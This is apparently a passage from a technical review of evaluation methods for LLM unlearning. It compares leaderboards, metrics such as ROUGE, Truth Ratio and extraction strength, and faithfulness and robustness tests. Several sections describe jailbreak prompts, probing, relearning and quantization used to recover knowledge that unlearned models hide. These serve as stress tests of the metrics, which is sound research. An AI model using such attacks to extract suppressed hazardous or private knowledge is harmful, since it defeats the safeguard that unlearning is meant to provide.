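| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.69 (4) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.14 (8) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |

SimNPO falls from first to sixth when privacy is left out, and GradDiff rises from last to first. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 6 keep their order, 19 reverse it and 3 are tied on the main leaderboard. That gives

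$$\tau_b = \frac{6 - 19}{\sqrt{25 \times 28}} \approx -0.49.$$

This calculation uses the printed scores and is not one of Dorna and colleagues' own results, though they warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings. The negative correlation is striking because the two leaderboards share two of their three components, which should make their rankings similar. Rounding doesn't explain it. The four methods at 0.14 or 0.15 are too close to separate, but treating them all as tied only moves the correlation to −0.48.

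### How much the harmonic mean contributes

The harmonic mean of three scores cannot exceed three times the lowest one. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO have privacy scores of 0.06, so they cannot get above 0.18 on the main leaderboard, whatever their other two scores are. This is why AltPO and IdkNLL tie at 0.15, even though AltPO scores 0.63 for memorization and IdkNLL, which has barely forgotten anything, scores 0.08.

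Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a method has to do well on everything. But this choice affects the ranking about as much as the decision to include privacy does. With an ordinary average of the same three scores, SimNPO would still come first, at 0.65, but GradDiff would come second, at 0.59, instead of last. The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to differences near zero. Models with privacy scores of 0.06 and 0.003 both behave quite unlike the reference, yet the first gets an overall score about 16 times as high.

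Whether such a heavy penalty makes sense depends on the purpose of unlearning. It suits the deletion of a medical record, where good utility shouldn't make up for a privacy leak. A developer removing hazardous knowledge may not care about membership inference, and would then find the second leaderboard more useful.

### What the methods were tuned for

The tuning favors the second leaderboard. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, although the settings they list come to 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO. For each method, they kept the model with the highest harmonic mean of memorization and utility. They left out privacy because their privacy score requires a retrained reference and matched unseen text, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

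That is a sensible reason, but it means they selected the models by the same score that the second leaderboard reports. The first leaderboard also scores these models on privacy, which the selection ignored and probably worked against. Always selecting the higher memorization score will favor an aggressive GradDiff model over a gentle one, and the aggressive one will look less like the reference. GradDiff's last place may therefore reflect the chosen model more than the method. Some of the rejected GradDiff runs might have done much better on the first leaderboard.

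SimNPO's first place has a similar weakness. Its memorization score of 0.32 is close to the reference's 0.31, and Dorna and colleagues credit it with avoiding over-unlearning. But the selection did not favor settings that stopped near the reference score. Perhaps none of SimNPO's 24 settings could increase forgetting without losing more utility.

### Does the retrained reference come first?

One way to choose between scoring rules is to score the retrained reference along with the unlearned models. If successful unlearning means matching that reference, a rule that ranks an unlearned model above it is flawed.

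With privacy included, the reference scores 0.58 and beats all eight methods. This is weaker support for the rule than it looks, because the privacy score measures closeness to the reference, so the reference gets 1.00 by construction. Even with that advantage, the reference would lose to a hypothetical method with 0.6 for memorization, 0.8 for privacy and 0.95 for utility, which would score 0.76, because the memorization score still rewards methods for forgetting more than the reference does.

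Without privacy, the reference fails to come first. Dorna and colleagues' appendix again gives it 0.58, but that appears to be the three-part score carried over. Its memorization score of 0.31 and utility score of 0.99 have a harmonic mean of

$$\frac{2}{1/0.31 + 1/0.99} \approx 0.47,$$

which is lower than the scores of six of the eight methods. Even the printed 0.58 would leave it behind four of them. Dorna and colleagues say that GradDiff leads this table because it over-unlearns, which is surely right.

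The membership tests may matter less than this suggests. Ranking the methods only by how close their memorization scores are to the reference's 0.31, without privacy or utility, puts SimNPO first and GradDiff last, and this ranking has a correlation of 0.79 with the main leaderboard. Much of the reversal therefore comes from the choice described at the start, between treating less remaining knowledge as better and treating a match with the reference as best. Including privacy in the score also rewards matching the reference.

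A rule that ignores the reference can still rank it first if no method forgets too much. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same harmonic mean of memorization and utility on TOFU, with Llama models of three sizes and forget sets of three sizes. The reference came first in all nine combinations, and no unlearned model exceeded its memorization score by more than 0.01. With Llama-3.2-1B and the largest forget set, the reference scored 0.64 overall, NPO 0.58 and GradDiff 0.52. GradDiff's memorization score in that comparison was 0.49, far below its 0.97 in Dorna and colleagues' tests. Because the reference's memorization score also differed, at 0.58 here and 0.31 in Dorna and colleagues' tests, the absolute scores in the two papers aren't comparable, even with a shared formula, benchmark and base model.

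### Equalizing retention before comparing

Any single score that combines forgetting and utility depends on a judgment about how much each should count. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, by Wang and colleagues, proposes avoiding this judgment by first adjusting every unlearned model to retain about the same amount of knowledge outside the forget set, then comparing the models only on how much of the forget set they retain.

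The adjustment blends each unlearned model with the original. If $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{after}}$ are the model's weights before and after unlearning, the blended model has the weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the original model. As $\alpha$ falls, knowledge of both the retain set and the forget set returns, fairly smoothly in the cases that Wang and colleagues plotted. They look for the largest $\alpha$ that preserves a set share of the original model's extraction strength on retained questions (95% for the small model Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B), which they can find quickly by repeatedly halving the range. They considered tuning each method to reach equal retention instead, but found that the results were too sensitive to small changes in settings,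 and each attempt would require unlearning again.

Gradient ascent and NPO show why this might help. The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors.

| Model | Retained questions, unadjusted | Forget set, unadjusted | Retained questions, adjusted | Forget set, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
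| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Before the adjustment, gradient ascent forgets more and NPO retains more, so neither is clearly better. But gradient ascent had wiped out everything, and making the model usable again requires mixing in so much of the original model that nearly all of the unwanted knowledge returns. After the adjustment, NPO recovers much of what it lost on the retained questions and hardly any of the forget set, so it is clearly the better method here.

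This result doesn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues ran the comparison in six settings (two models, each with three sizes of forget set). NPO and gradient ascent each win three settings when scored on the original wording of the answers, but NPO wins five when scored on paraphrased answers.

Retention is also not exactly equal after the adjustment. In the example above, the threshold is 90% of the original 0.83, or about 0.74, but NPO reaches only 0.72. With Phi-1.5 and the same forget set, retention on the original wording ranges from 86% to 101% of the original model's. This may be because the search procedure, as printed, returns the last value of $\alpha$ it tried, even if that value missed the threshold. These differences are too small to explain a gap as large as 0.70 against 0.11, but they could change the ranking of some of the other methods, whose scores are closer together.

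The ranking also depends on the threshold for how much of its original retention a model must keep. When Llama-2-7B has to keep 60%, gradient ascent ranks third of six methods for forgetting on the original wording, ahead of NPO. At 90%, it ranks last and NPO ranks second. These scores come from Wang and colleagues, although they report that changing the threshold leaves this ranking the same. At the 60% threshold, NPO also retained more than gradient ascent (0.64 against 0.47), so the two weren't compared at equal retention. Still, people may reasonably prefer different methods depending on whether they can tolerate a badly damaged model, and calibration leaves that judgment to whoever sets the threshold.

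Dorna and colleagues object that the procedure relies entirely on extraction strength, which measures both what the model has forgotten and what it has kept. It was the best single metric overall in their own tests, but they say nobody has shown that it captures every aspect of unlearned knowledge. Unlike TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's PrivLeak, it doesn't penalize over-unlearning. It also can't distinguish gibberish from polite wrong answers, because a model that gives either in response to forget-set questions has an extraction strength near 0. They add that their own leaderboard has the same limitations to a smaller degree.

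### Exact and paraphrased answers

Extraction strength depends on one particular wording of the answer, so Wang and colleagues also computed it on TOFU's paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the syntax and word order. The scores below are for Phi-1.5 after unlearning 5% of the authors and applying the adjustment. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Method | Original wording (rank) | Paraphrased (rank) |
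|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.296 (1) | 0.235 (6) |
| KL | 0.377 (2) | 0.161 (3) |
| NPO | 0.377 (3) | 0.151 (2) |
| GradDiff | 0.414 (4) | 0.005 (1) |
| RMU | 0.425 (5) | 0.215 (4) |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.452 (6) | 0.234 (5) |
| No unlearning | 0.562 | 0.237 |

Gradient ascent ranks first on the original wording, where it roughly halves extraction strength, but last on the paraphrases, where the score is almost the same as before unlearning. Kendall's tau between the two columns, again calculated from the printed scores, is −0.07, so a method's rank in one column is almost useless for predicting its rank in the other.

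Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that gradient ascent trained the model to avoid certain strings of words rather than the facts in them. That is plausible, because the method directly lowers the probability of the original wording, but it requires both columns to describe the same model, and they may not. The blend could have been chosen once, using retained questions in their original wording, or separately for each column, and the paper doesn't specify which. Its tuning results suggest separate choices, since one RMU run with Llama-2-7B has a retention score of 0.74 on the original wording and exactly 0 on the paraphrases. A single blended model that reproduced retained answers that well would be unlikely to fail on every paraphrase of them. A failed search in the paraphrase column is a simpler explanation.

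If the columns do use different blends, the drop from first to last reflects both how far forgetting carries over to new wording and how much of the original model had to be mixed back in to reach each column's retention target. Scoring one blended model on both wordings would separate the two effects. Without that test, the table supports the claim that the choice of wording can reverse a calibrated ranking, but gives only weak evidence that a single model forgot the specific wording while retaining the facts.

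### Word overlap and language-model judges

Prepared paraphrases can't cover every way of wording an answer. An alternative is to let the model answer freely and have a second language model judge whether the answer reveals the fact. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses examples from TOFU to show why ROUGE is a poor substitute for such a judge. ROUGE can make a method look worse than it is by giving high scores to wrong forget-set answers, as in the Montenegro example, or low scores to correct retain-set answers that use different words.

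The opposite error, counting knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it, may be more serious. Li, Wang and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, typically writes in. The correct answer is English, "to reach a global audience". The model replied that she mainly writes in English. Its ROUGE score was 0.20, and the probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, so both metrics would count the answer as forgotten. This example alone proves little, because a model that had never heard of the author might well guess English too.

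Their comparison with a retrained model is better evidence. They had a language model rate how similar each unlearned model's answers were to the original ones, and NPO's answers came out considerably more similar than the retrained model's. Guessing can't account for that, since both models can guess. The memorization score doesn't detect any such difference. On the same forget set with Llama-3.2-1B, NPO and the retrained model both got 0.58. (The two NPO models may not be identical, because the leaderboard version also trained on the retain set.)

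They trace the problem to the fact that a language model's probabilities for all possible answers sum to one, so when unlearning lowers the probability of one answer, others become more likely. To see which ones, they sampled alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by likelihood, and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Much of the probability went to alternatives that were already likely under the original model, and most of those reworded the same fact. Under gradient ascent, these alternatives eventually became unlikely too, and the model lost its ability to write. One reply just repeated the word "always" and scored a perfect 0 on all three forgetting metrics. Under NPO, the alternatives stayed likely. The resulting error favors any method that lowers the probability of the reference wording, as several methods on the leaderboards do, so it doesn't average out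 over many questions.

Li, Wang and colleagues then propose two methods that also suppress the model's own likely rewordings. On Llama-3.1-8B, these methods have memorization-utility means of 0.63 and 0.64, almost the same as NPO's 0.63, but the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates them above the existing methods on both fluency and dissimilarity from the original answer. Those ratings may well be right, but the same researchers designed the methods and wrote the grading instructions, and both target rewording, so the size of the advantage needs to be checked using someone else's criteria.

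*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts and ROUGE-L scores with human judgments on 360 queries. The judge matched the human judgments almost perfectly, while ROUGE-L matched them poorly, so the judge is more reliable when the two disagree about what a reply says. Replacing ROUGE-L with the judge changed both the order of methods on RWKU and the gaps between them. The paper's protocol also tests each model with paraphrased questions. *Learning What to Forget* adopts this protocol and reports the worst result across the paraphrases of each forget-set question, so that a method gets no credit for blocking only the phrasing it trained on.

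The choice of judge could also make rankings conflict. In *GRACE* (2026), three models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, GLM 5.1 and Kimi-k2.6) graded the same answers on six dimensions. They agreed strongly on five, including all three utility dimensions, where Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.86 and 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The exception must therefore be one of the three forget-set dimensions, which cover leakage of the answer, the quality of the replacement answer, and coherence. Even when all three judges agree, they can miss knowledge that a model retains when it refuses to answer, because they only read its replies.

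## Testing metrics on models known to have or lack the knowledge

When ROUGE and a language-model judge disagree about an unlearned model, researchers usually can't check either score, because nobody knows for certain what the model still knows. They can get around this by training one model on a set of facts and another without them. A good forgetting metric should show more knowledge in the first model. Dorna and colleagues built a test on this idea and call the property it measures faithfulness. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of experiment.

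### How the test works

1. Train one pool of models on data that includes the target facts, and a matched pool on data that doesn't.
2. Within each pool, vary the format of the training text and the training settings, so that a metric can't succeed just by picking up a familiar style of answer.
3. Score every model with every metric, reversing scores where necessary so that higher means more remaining knowledge.
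4. For each metric, calculate how well the scores separate the two pools.

The last step uses the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, the same AUC that summarises membership inference tests, but here it compares models instead of texts. Suppose an evaluator picks a threshold and labels every model above it as knowing. Some share of the knowing models will be above the threshold, and so will some share of the unknowing ones. Plotting the first share against the second for every possible threshold gives the curve. The area under it has a simpler reading, which *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* gives for medical tests: it is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. For a metric $m$, a knowing pool $P$ and an unknowing pool $N$,

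$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(m(p) > m(n)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(m(p) = m(n)\big),$$

where $p$ and $n$ are random models from the two pools.

Suppose three models with the knowledge score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each model in the first group with each in the second gives nine pairs. Only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is $8/9 \approx 0.89$. A metric that scored models at random would get about 0.5.

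AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the models with the knowledge had scored 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 and those without it 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, the AUC would be 1. A reader therefore can't infer from a high AUC how much less knowledge one unlearned model has than another when their scores differ by 0.1.

### Sixty models trained on TOFU

Dorna and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained every model on the 180 retained authors, and the pools differ in the models' other training data.

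| Pool | Additional training data |
|---|---|
| Knowing | The original questions and answers about the other 20 authors |
| Knowing | The same questions with reworded answers |
| Knowing | Long biographies containing the same facts |
| Unknowing | None |
| Unknowing | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Unknowing | Biographies of real celebrities |

They trained on each of the six datasets at five learning rates and saved each model after 5 and 10 passes over the data, which gives 30 models per pool. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the reworded and wrong answers, and Gemini turned each author's 20 question-answer pairs into a Wikipedia-style biography. TOFU normally tests a model on the same questions it trained on, so they used paraphrased questions for testing.

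Two of the datasets make the test difficult. The wrong-answer models were trained on every question about the 20 authors and learned how the answers are usually phrased, but not the facts. The biography models learned the facts from text that was not in question-and-answer form. A metric that responds mainly to phrasing may rank the wrong-answer models above the biography models.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* later ran the same kind of test with the same base model and, again, 30 TOFU models in each pool. The table gives both studies' AUCs for the 12 metrics they share.

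| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 |
| Min-K% (membership) | 0.93 | 0.907 |
| LOSS (membership) | 0.93 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.891 |
| Zlib (membership) | 0.92 | 0.867 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.817 |
| ROUGE against a paraphrased answer | 0.89 | 0.832 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.757 |
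| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.816 |
| Min-K%++ (membership) | 0.81 | 0.816 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.707 |

(The jailbreak prompt makes the model's reply begin with "Sure, here is the answer:".)

Pairing each of the 30 models in one pool with each of the 30 in the other gives 900 pairs. In the first study, the Truth Ratio gets about 45 of these wrong, ROUGE about 190 and paraphrased probability about 260. The two studies largely agree on the order of the metrics, with a Kendall's tau-b of 0.88 calculated from the printed scores. This suggests that the results are repeatable, but because the studies share a benchmark and a base model, it doesn't show that the results would hold on others.

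Small differences at the top of the table mean little. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that there are several ways to estimate the standard error of an AUC. A common formula gives standard errors of about 0.03 for the Truth Ratio, 0.04 for extraction strength, 0.06 for ROUGE and 0.07 for paraphrased probability. These are probably too low because the formula treats the 30 models as independent, but ten models share each dataset and each training run contributes two models. However, all the metrics score the same models, which makes comparisons between metrics somewhat more precise. The six metrics between 0.90 and 0.95 are too close to rank. The gap between the Truth Ratio and ROUGE is probably real, especially since it appears in both studies.

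A metric can also have a good AUC and still fail systematically. If it ranked all ten biography models below all ten wrong-answer models but ordered every other pair correctly, it would get 100 of 900 pairs wrong and have an AUC of 0.89, even though it measured phrasing rather than knowledge in the most important comparison. Publishing the AUC for each pair of datasets would reveal this.

Membership tests are designed to detect whether a model was trained on certain text. They do well partly because, in these pools, the models trained on the facts are exactly the models that know them. A metric that detected only exposure to the facts would therefore score as well as one that detected usable knowledge. The tests also need unseen text, which Dorna and colleagues produced by repeating TOFU's original procedure for inventing fictional authors.

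### Why shared wording misleads ROUGE

Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's answers are long and descriptive, while MUSE's are often a single word. A model can therefore score well on ROUGE by repeating the standard phrasing of a TOFU answer. For example, a wrong-answer model that gives the Carmen Montenegro answer with "Romance" as the genre still scores 0.8. A biography model might correctly reply "Her books are mostly historical fiction" but score only 0.2, because its reply shares just two of the reference answer's ten words.

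Some evaluators use a version of ROUGE that also takes account of the length of the reply. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) defines it as

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $R$ is the usual recall and $P$ divides the same overlap by the number of words in the reply. For the wrong answer, eight of whose nine words match, $P = 8/9$ and $F \approx 0.84$. For the correct one, $P = 2/6$ and $F = 0.25$. The ignorant model still wins easily. Averaging over 400 questions doesn't remove the error either, because the wrong-answer models have learned the usual phrasing for all of them.

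Comparing the reply with a paraphrased reference answer raises ROUGE's AUC from 0.79 to 0.89 in one study and from 0.72 to 0.83 in the other, presumably because fewer of the stock phrases match. The same change lowers the AUC of answer probability from 0.82 to 0.71 in both studies.

Dorna and colleagues' version of the Truth Ratio compares the paraphrased probability with the probability of a false answer in similar wording. Suppose a biography model gives the true paraphrase a probability of 0.2 and the false answer 0.1, while a wrong-answer model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. On paraphrased probability alone, the wrong-answer model appears to know more, because it finds the whole style of answer more likely. The Truth Ratios are $0.2/(0.2+0.1) \approx 0.67$ and $0.4/(0.4+0.6) = 0.40$, which put the two models in the right order. Adding the false answer moves the metric from last place, at 0.71,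 to first, at 0.95. Using the wrong-answer models may slightly inflate the Truth Ratio's score, since they learned to prefer false answers, although different models wrote those answers and the ones TOFU uses for scoring.

*Revisiting the Past* applies a similar idea to generated text. GPT-4o compares the unlearned model's reply with several candidates and picks the most similar: the true answer, some false answers, and the reply of a model trained without the forget set. The unlearned model gets credit for forgetting whenever GPT-4o picks anything except the true answer. This should avoid ROUGE's problem with phrasing, but none of the pool studies has tested a language-model judge. This gap matters because the judge in *Unlearning That Lasts* matched human readers much better than ROUGE did.

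### The same test on image-and-text models

*Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026) repeated the test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The facts came from MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of profiles of invented people with pictures. The pools again combined six datasets with five learning rates. The datasets for models without the knowledge followed the TOFU design, with wrong answers and celebrity biographies.

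The table gives the AUCs for all 13 metrics, including several not yet described. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences, GradNorm is a membership test based on how much training on a text would change the model's weights, and cloze questions test whether the model can fill in a blank. The KS-Test and the Jensen–Shannon distance measure how much a model's scores differ from those of a retrained reference.

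| Metric | AUC |
|---|---|
| KS-Test | 0.991 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.934 |
| Answer probability | 0.924 |
| BLEU | 0.910 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 |
| Zlib (membership) | 0.826 |
| Min-K% (membership) | 0.816 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.814 |
| LOSS (membership) | 0.813 |
| GradNorm (membership) | 0.813 |
| Cloze accuracy | 0.626 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.604 |
| Min-K%++ (membership) | 0.586 |

The KS-Test compares a model's Truth Ratios with those of a reference model, which appears to raise the AUC from 0.814 to 0.991. Some of that gain may come from the experiment's design, because the reference was trained only on the retained people, as was one of the three groups of models in the unknowing pool. The KS-Test therefore measures distance from a model much like some of those it is meant to identify. The wrong-answer and celebrity-biography models also had to score close to that reference,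 which is harder to achieve. A reference doesn't always help. When *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* rescaled four membership tests against a reference, three of the AUCs fell slightly and the fourth barely changed.

The bottom three metrics may be no better than guessing. Even with 30 models in each pool, the standard error of an AUC near 0.6 is about 0.07, so all three are within two standard errors of chance.

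The poor results for cloze and classification accuracy may be due to the models as much as the metrics. On the forget set, *Open-MMUnlearning*'s original model, which had trained on the facts, answered 13.5% of cloze questions correctly, and the reference, which had not, answered 12.5%. These percentages fit a set of 96 questions, in which case the difference is one question. Their classification accuracies were 38.8% and 36.7%, and on a second set of test questions the reference did better on both tasks. Training did have some effect, since the average probability of the correct answer was 0.50 in the original model and 0.25 in the reference. But a model that has trained on a fact and still can't answer questions about it is a doubtful example of a model that has the knowledge. If the pool contains many such models, a low AUC doesn't prove that the metric is bad, and the result raises doubts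 about MLLMU-Bench itself.

The two word-overlap metrics do better here than ROUGE did on TOFU. One likely reason is that the models with the knowledge had an easier change of format. For one dataset, GPT-4o reworded the questions. For the other, which appears to be the "biography" dataset, it expanded each answer to two or three sentences that still had to answer the original question. The TOFU biography models were never trained on the facts in that form.

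Seven metrics appear in both this table and Dorna and colleagues' results, and their order changes considerably. The Truth Ratio and three of the membership tests led on TOFU but fall behind answer probability and ROUGE here. Kendall's tau-b between the two sets of AUCs is −0.29. With only seven metrics and several nearly tied scores, this doesn't show a real reversal, but it gives no sign that a metric's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on the other. The cause is hard to identify because the studies differ in base model, kind of data and some details of scoring.

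### Models between the two extremes

A metric that separates models trained on the facts from models that never saw them may still do badly on unlearned models, which usually fall in between. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* offers some evidence on this for its proposed metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, which had the highest AUC of the paper's 20 metrics at 0.971.

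The score tests whether the original model can still recover a fact from the unlearned model's internal activations. The evaluator runs the original model on a question and its answer, but replaces its activations at one layer with another model's, at the positions where the key phrase of the answer is predicted. This usually lowers the log-probability of that phrase. The evaluator measures the drop with activations from the retrained reference, which lacks the knowledge, and again with activations from the unlearned model. The unlearned model's drop divided by the reference's, limited to between 0 and 1, gives the share of the knowledge erased at that layer. The full score averages this share over layers, giving more weight to those where the reference causes a larger drop, and then over questions.

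To check values between the extremes, the paper scored models that had trained on part of the forget set. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.15 when the model had missed 10% of the forget set and 0.50 when it had missed half. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.10 and 0.46. These scores are encouragingly close to the fraction missed, but the paper doesn't report the same check for the other 19 metrics. The models also knew some authors normally and others not at all, whereas unlearning can weaken every fact slightly, which would test a metric's sensitivity differently.

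The threshold that best separates the two pools is 0.77, and the paper suggests using it to classify a model as erased. Because scores are proportional to the share of facts forgotten, a model that had completely forgotten 80% of the facts and kept the other 20% intact would score about 0.8 and pass. That might be acceptable for some purposes, but not if the remaining facts came from the records of patients who had asked for deletion.

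Hidden knowledge is harder to test, because the pools only show whether a metric detects knowledge that a model hasn't been trained to suppress. In the same study, another metric based on internal activations, the logit lens, had an AUC of 0.927. It applies the original model's output layer directly to each layer's activations to try to read the answer, skipping the layers in between. The logit lens and the depth score both do very well on the pools, but they disagreed about the phrase "historical fiction" on a model unlearned with IdkDPO. The logit lens score was 0.80, indicating that most of the knowledge was gone, and the depth score was 0.21, indicating that most of it remained.

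The paper favors the depth score's result. Unlearning may have changed how the activations represent the fact, so that the output layer can't decode it directly but the original model's remaining layers still can. This explanation is plausible, and the comparison with the reference addresses the objection that the original model supplies the answer itself. But neither one example nor the high AUCs can establish which metric is usually right.

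The test would be harder if the pool of models that have the knowledge included some that were trained on the facts and then trained to refuse questions about them. Researchers could put the refusal training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and then remove it to confirm that the facts are still there. A metric that ranked these models alongside those without the knowledge would have failed to detect hidden knowledge, which is the most important failure for safety.

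All the facts in these tests came from short finetuning runs on synthetic profiles. Each study used one benchmark and one base model, and Dorna and colleagues say that their findings need testing on more setups. To build a pool of models that lack knowledge normally picked up during pretraining, such as facts about viruses or Stephen King, researchers would have to pretrain several models without the relevant sources, which would take far more compute than finetuning 60 small ones.

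## Testing whether scores survive attack, further training or compression

The model pools leave out models that know the facts but have learned to hide them. To test for this case, researchers take an unlearned model with a low score, attack it, train it further or compress it, and score it again. A sharp rise suggests that the model already had the knowledge when it was first scored and the metric failed to detect it. Researchers call a metric robust if its score changes little after these interventions.

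### Correlating scores before and after an attack

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tests five metrics this way on TOFU. Three are ROUGE, exact memorization and extraction strength. The others are perplexity, which rises as the correct answer becomes less likely, and KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The test covers two base models, three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and training to say "I don't know"), which makes 24 combinations. Each unlearned model then goes through four interventions:

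- Jailbreak prompts press the model to answer anyway.
- Probing uses an extra linear layer to turn the model's internal activations into words, at three depths in the network.
- Relearning finetunes the model on the forget set for one pass.
- Token noise leaves the model alone and replaces 5% of the tokens in the reference answer with random ones.

Wang and colleagues justify the test with a causal argument. A model's knowledge affects both its behavior and any reasonable metric. An attack changes the model's surface behavior without changing its knowledge. A metric that tracks knowledge should therefore give similar results before and after the attack, while one that tracks surface behavior will not.

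The test is whether the scores after an attack are an increasing linear function of the scores before it, which would keep the models in the same order. The scores themselves can change, because an attack may shift all of them. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores fit this pattern, and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

This is a lenient standard. Suppose three models have extraction strengths of 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 before an attack and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 after it. The correlation is 1, even though the metric badly underestimated how much knowledge remained in all three models. A high correlation may be enough for choosing between methods, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Broken models can also inflate the correlation, just as they inflate agreement between metrics, because they may well score 0 before and after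 the attack.

Relearning disturbed the scores most. Extraction strength had the highest correlation under relearning, and ROUGE had the lowest. Extraction strength also did best under probing, where perplexity on text outside the forget set had a negative correlation. Jailbreak prompts and token noise had less effect. ROUGE was again the least robust to them, while extraction strength, exact memorization and perplexity were similarly robust. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend extraction strength.

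That recommendation depends mostly on relearning and probing, and both are questionable tests. Relearning violates the causal argument because training on the forget set puts knowledge back into the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that jailbreak prompts and probing should count for more. But jailbreak prompts barely separate the three best metrics, leaving only probing to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on the whole TOFU dataset, including the forget set, so a probe could have learned some of the answers itself.

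Later studies give some reason to doubt probing. Dorna and colleagues probed models using an output layer trained only on the retain set. The probed models scored poorly on every metric, so the team left probing out of its ranking. *Open-MMUnlearning* also left it out. At one layer, its probe gave a forgetting score of 0.993 to the original model, which had trained on the facts, and 0.984 to the retrained reference, which had not. Because the probe didn't detect the facts in the original model at that layer, it couldn't show whether unlearning had removed them.

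### Comparing recovery with the retrained reference

Dorna and colleagues replace the linear standard with a comparison to the retrained reference. They ask whether the unlearned model relearns the forget set faster than the reference learns it. If $m$ is a metric on which higher scores mean more knowledge, robustness to relearning is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}},\ 1\right).$$

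Suppose one pass over the 400 forget-set questions raises the metric from 0.20 to 0.50 on the reference model and from 0.20 to 0.70 on the unlearned model. Then $R = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6$. The cap gives a metric no extra credit when the unlearned model learns more slowly than the reference.

Because the formula compares gains, an over-unlearned model can score as if it still had hidden knowledge. If the unlearned model instead starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.50, it ends level with the reference, but its gain is 0.45, so $R$ is only 0.67.

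The other test quantizes the model to 4 bits per weight. Quantization adds no data, so a rise in the score suggests that the model already had the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues apply quantization only to models unlearned at a low learning rate, where it has the most effect, presumably because rounding the weights can undo small changes.

Their printed formula divides the score after quantization by the score before it, going by the labels they define for relearning. That appears to be a slip. A rise from 0.20 to 0.40 would give 2, which the cap turns into a perfect 1, and only a fall would lower the result. Their text and figures treat rises as the sign of an unreliable metric, which requires the opposite order:

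$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}}},\ 1\right)$$

The same rise then gives $Q = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5$. Unlike $R$, $Q$ does not include a reference model. If quantization also raised the reference's score, the rise would reflect a side effect of compression rather than hidden knowledge, but $Q$ would still penalize the metric.

### Which metrics hold up on text models

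Dorna and colleagues start with about 400 unlearned models from eight methods and filter them twice. They first drop models that have lost more than 20% of their utility. Then, for each metric, they drop models whose score doesn't qualify as unlearned, using the threshold that best separated the two pools in the faithfulness test. The remaining models still work and have a reassuring score, so a developer would be tempted to trust them. Because the second filter differs by metric, each metric is tested on a somewhat different set of models, and small differences between metrics may come from the selection.

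In the results below, robustness is the harmonic mean of the quantization and relearning scores. The overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

| Metric | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
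| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE against a paraphrased answer | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Answer probability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Zlib (membership) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
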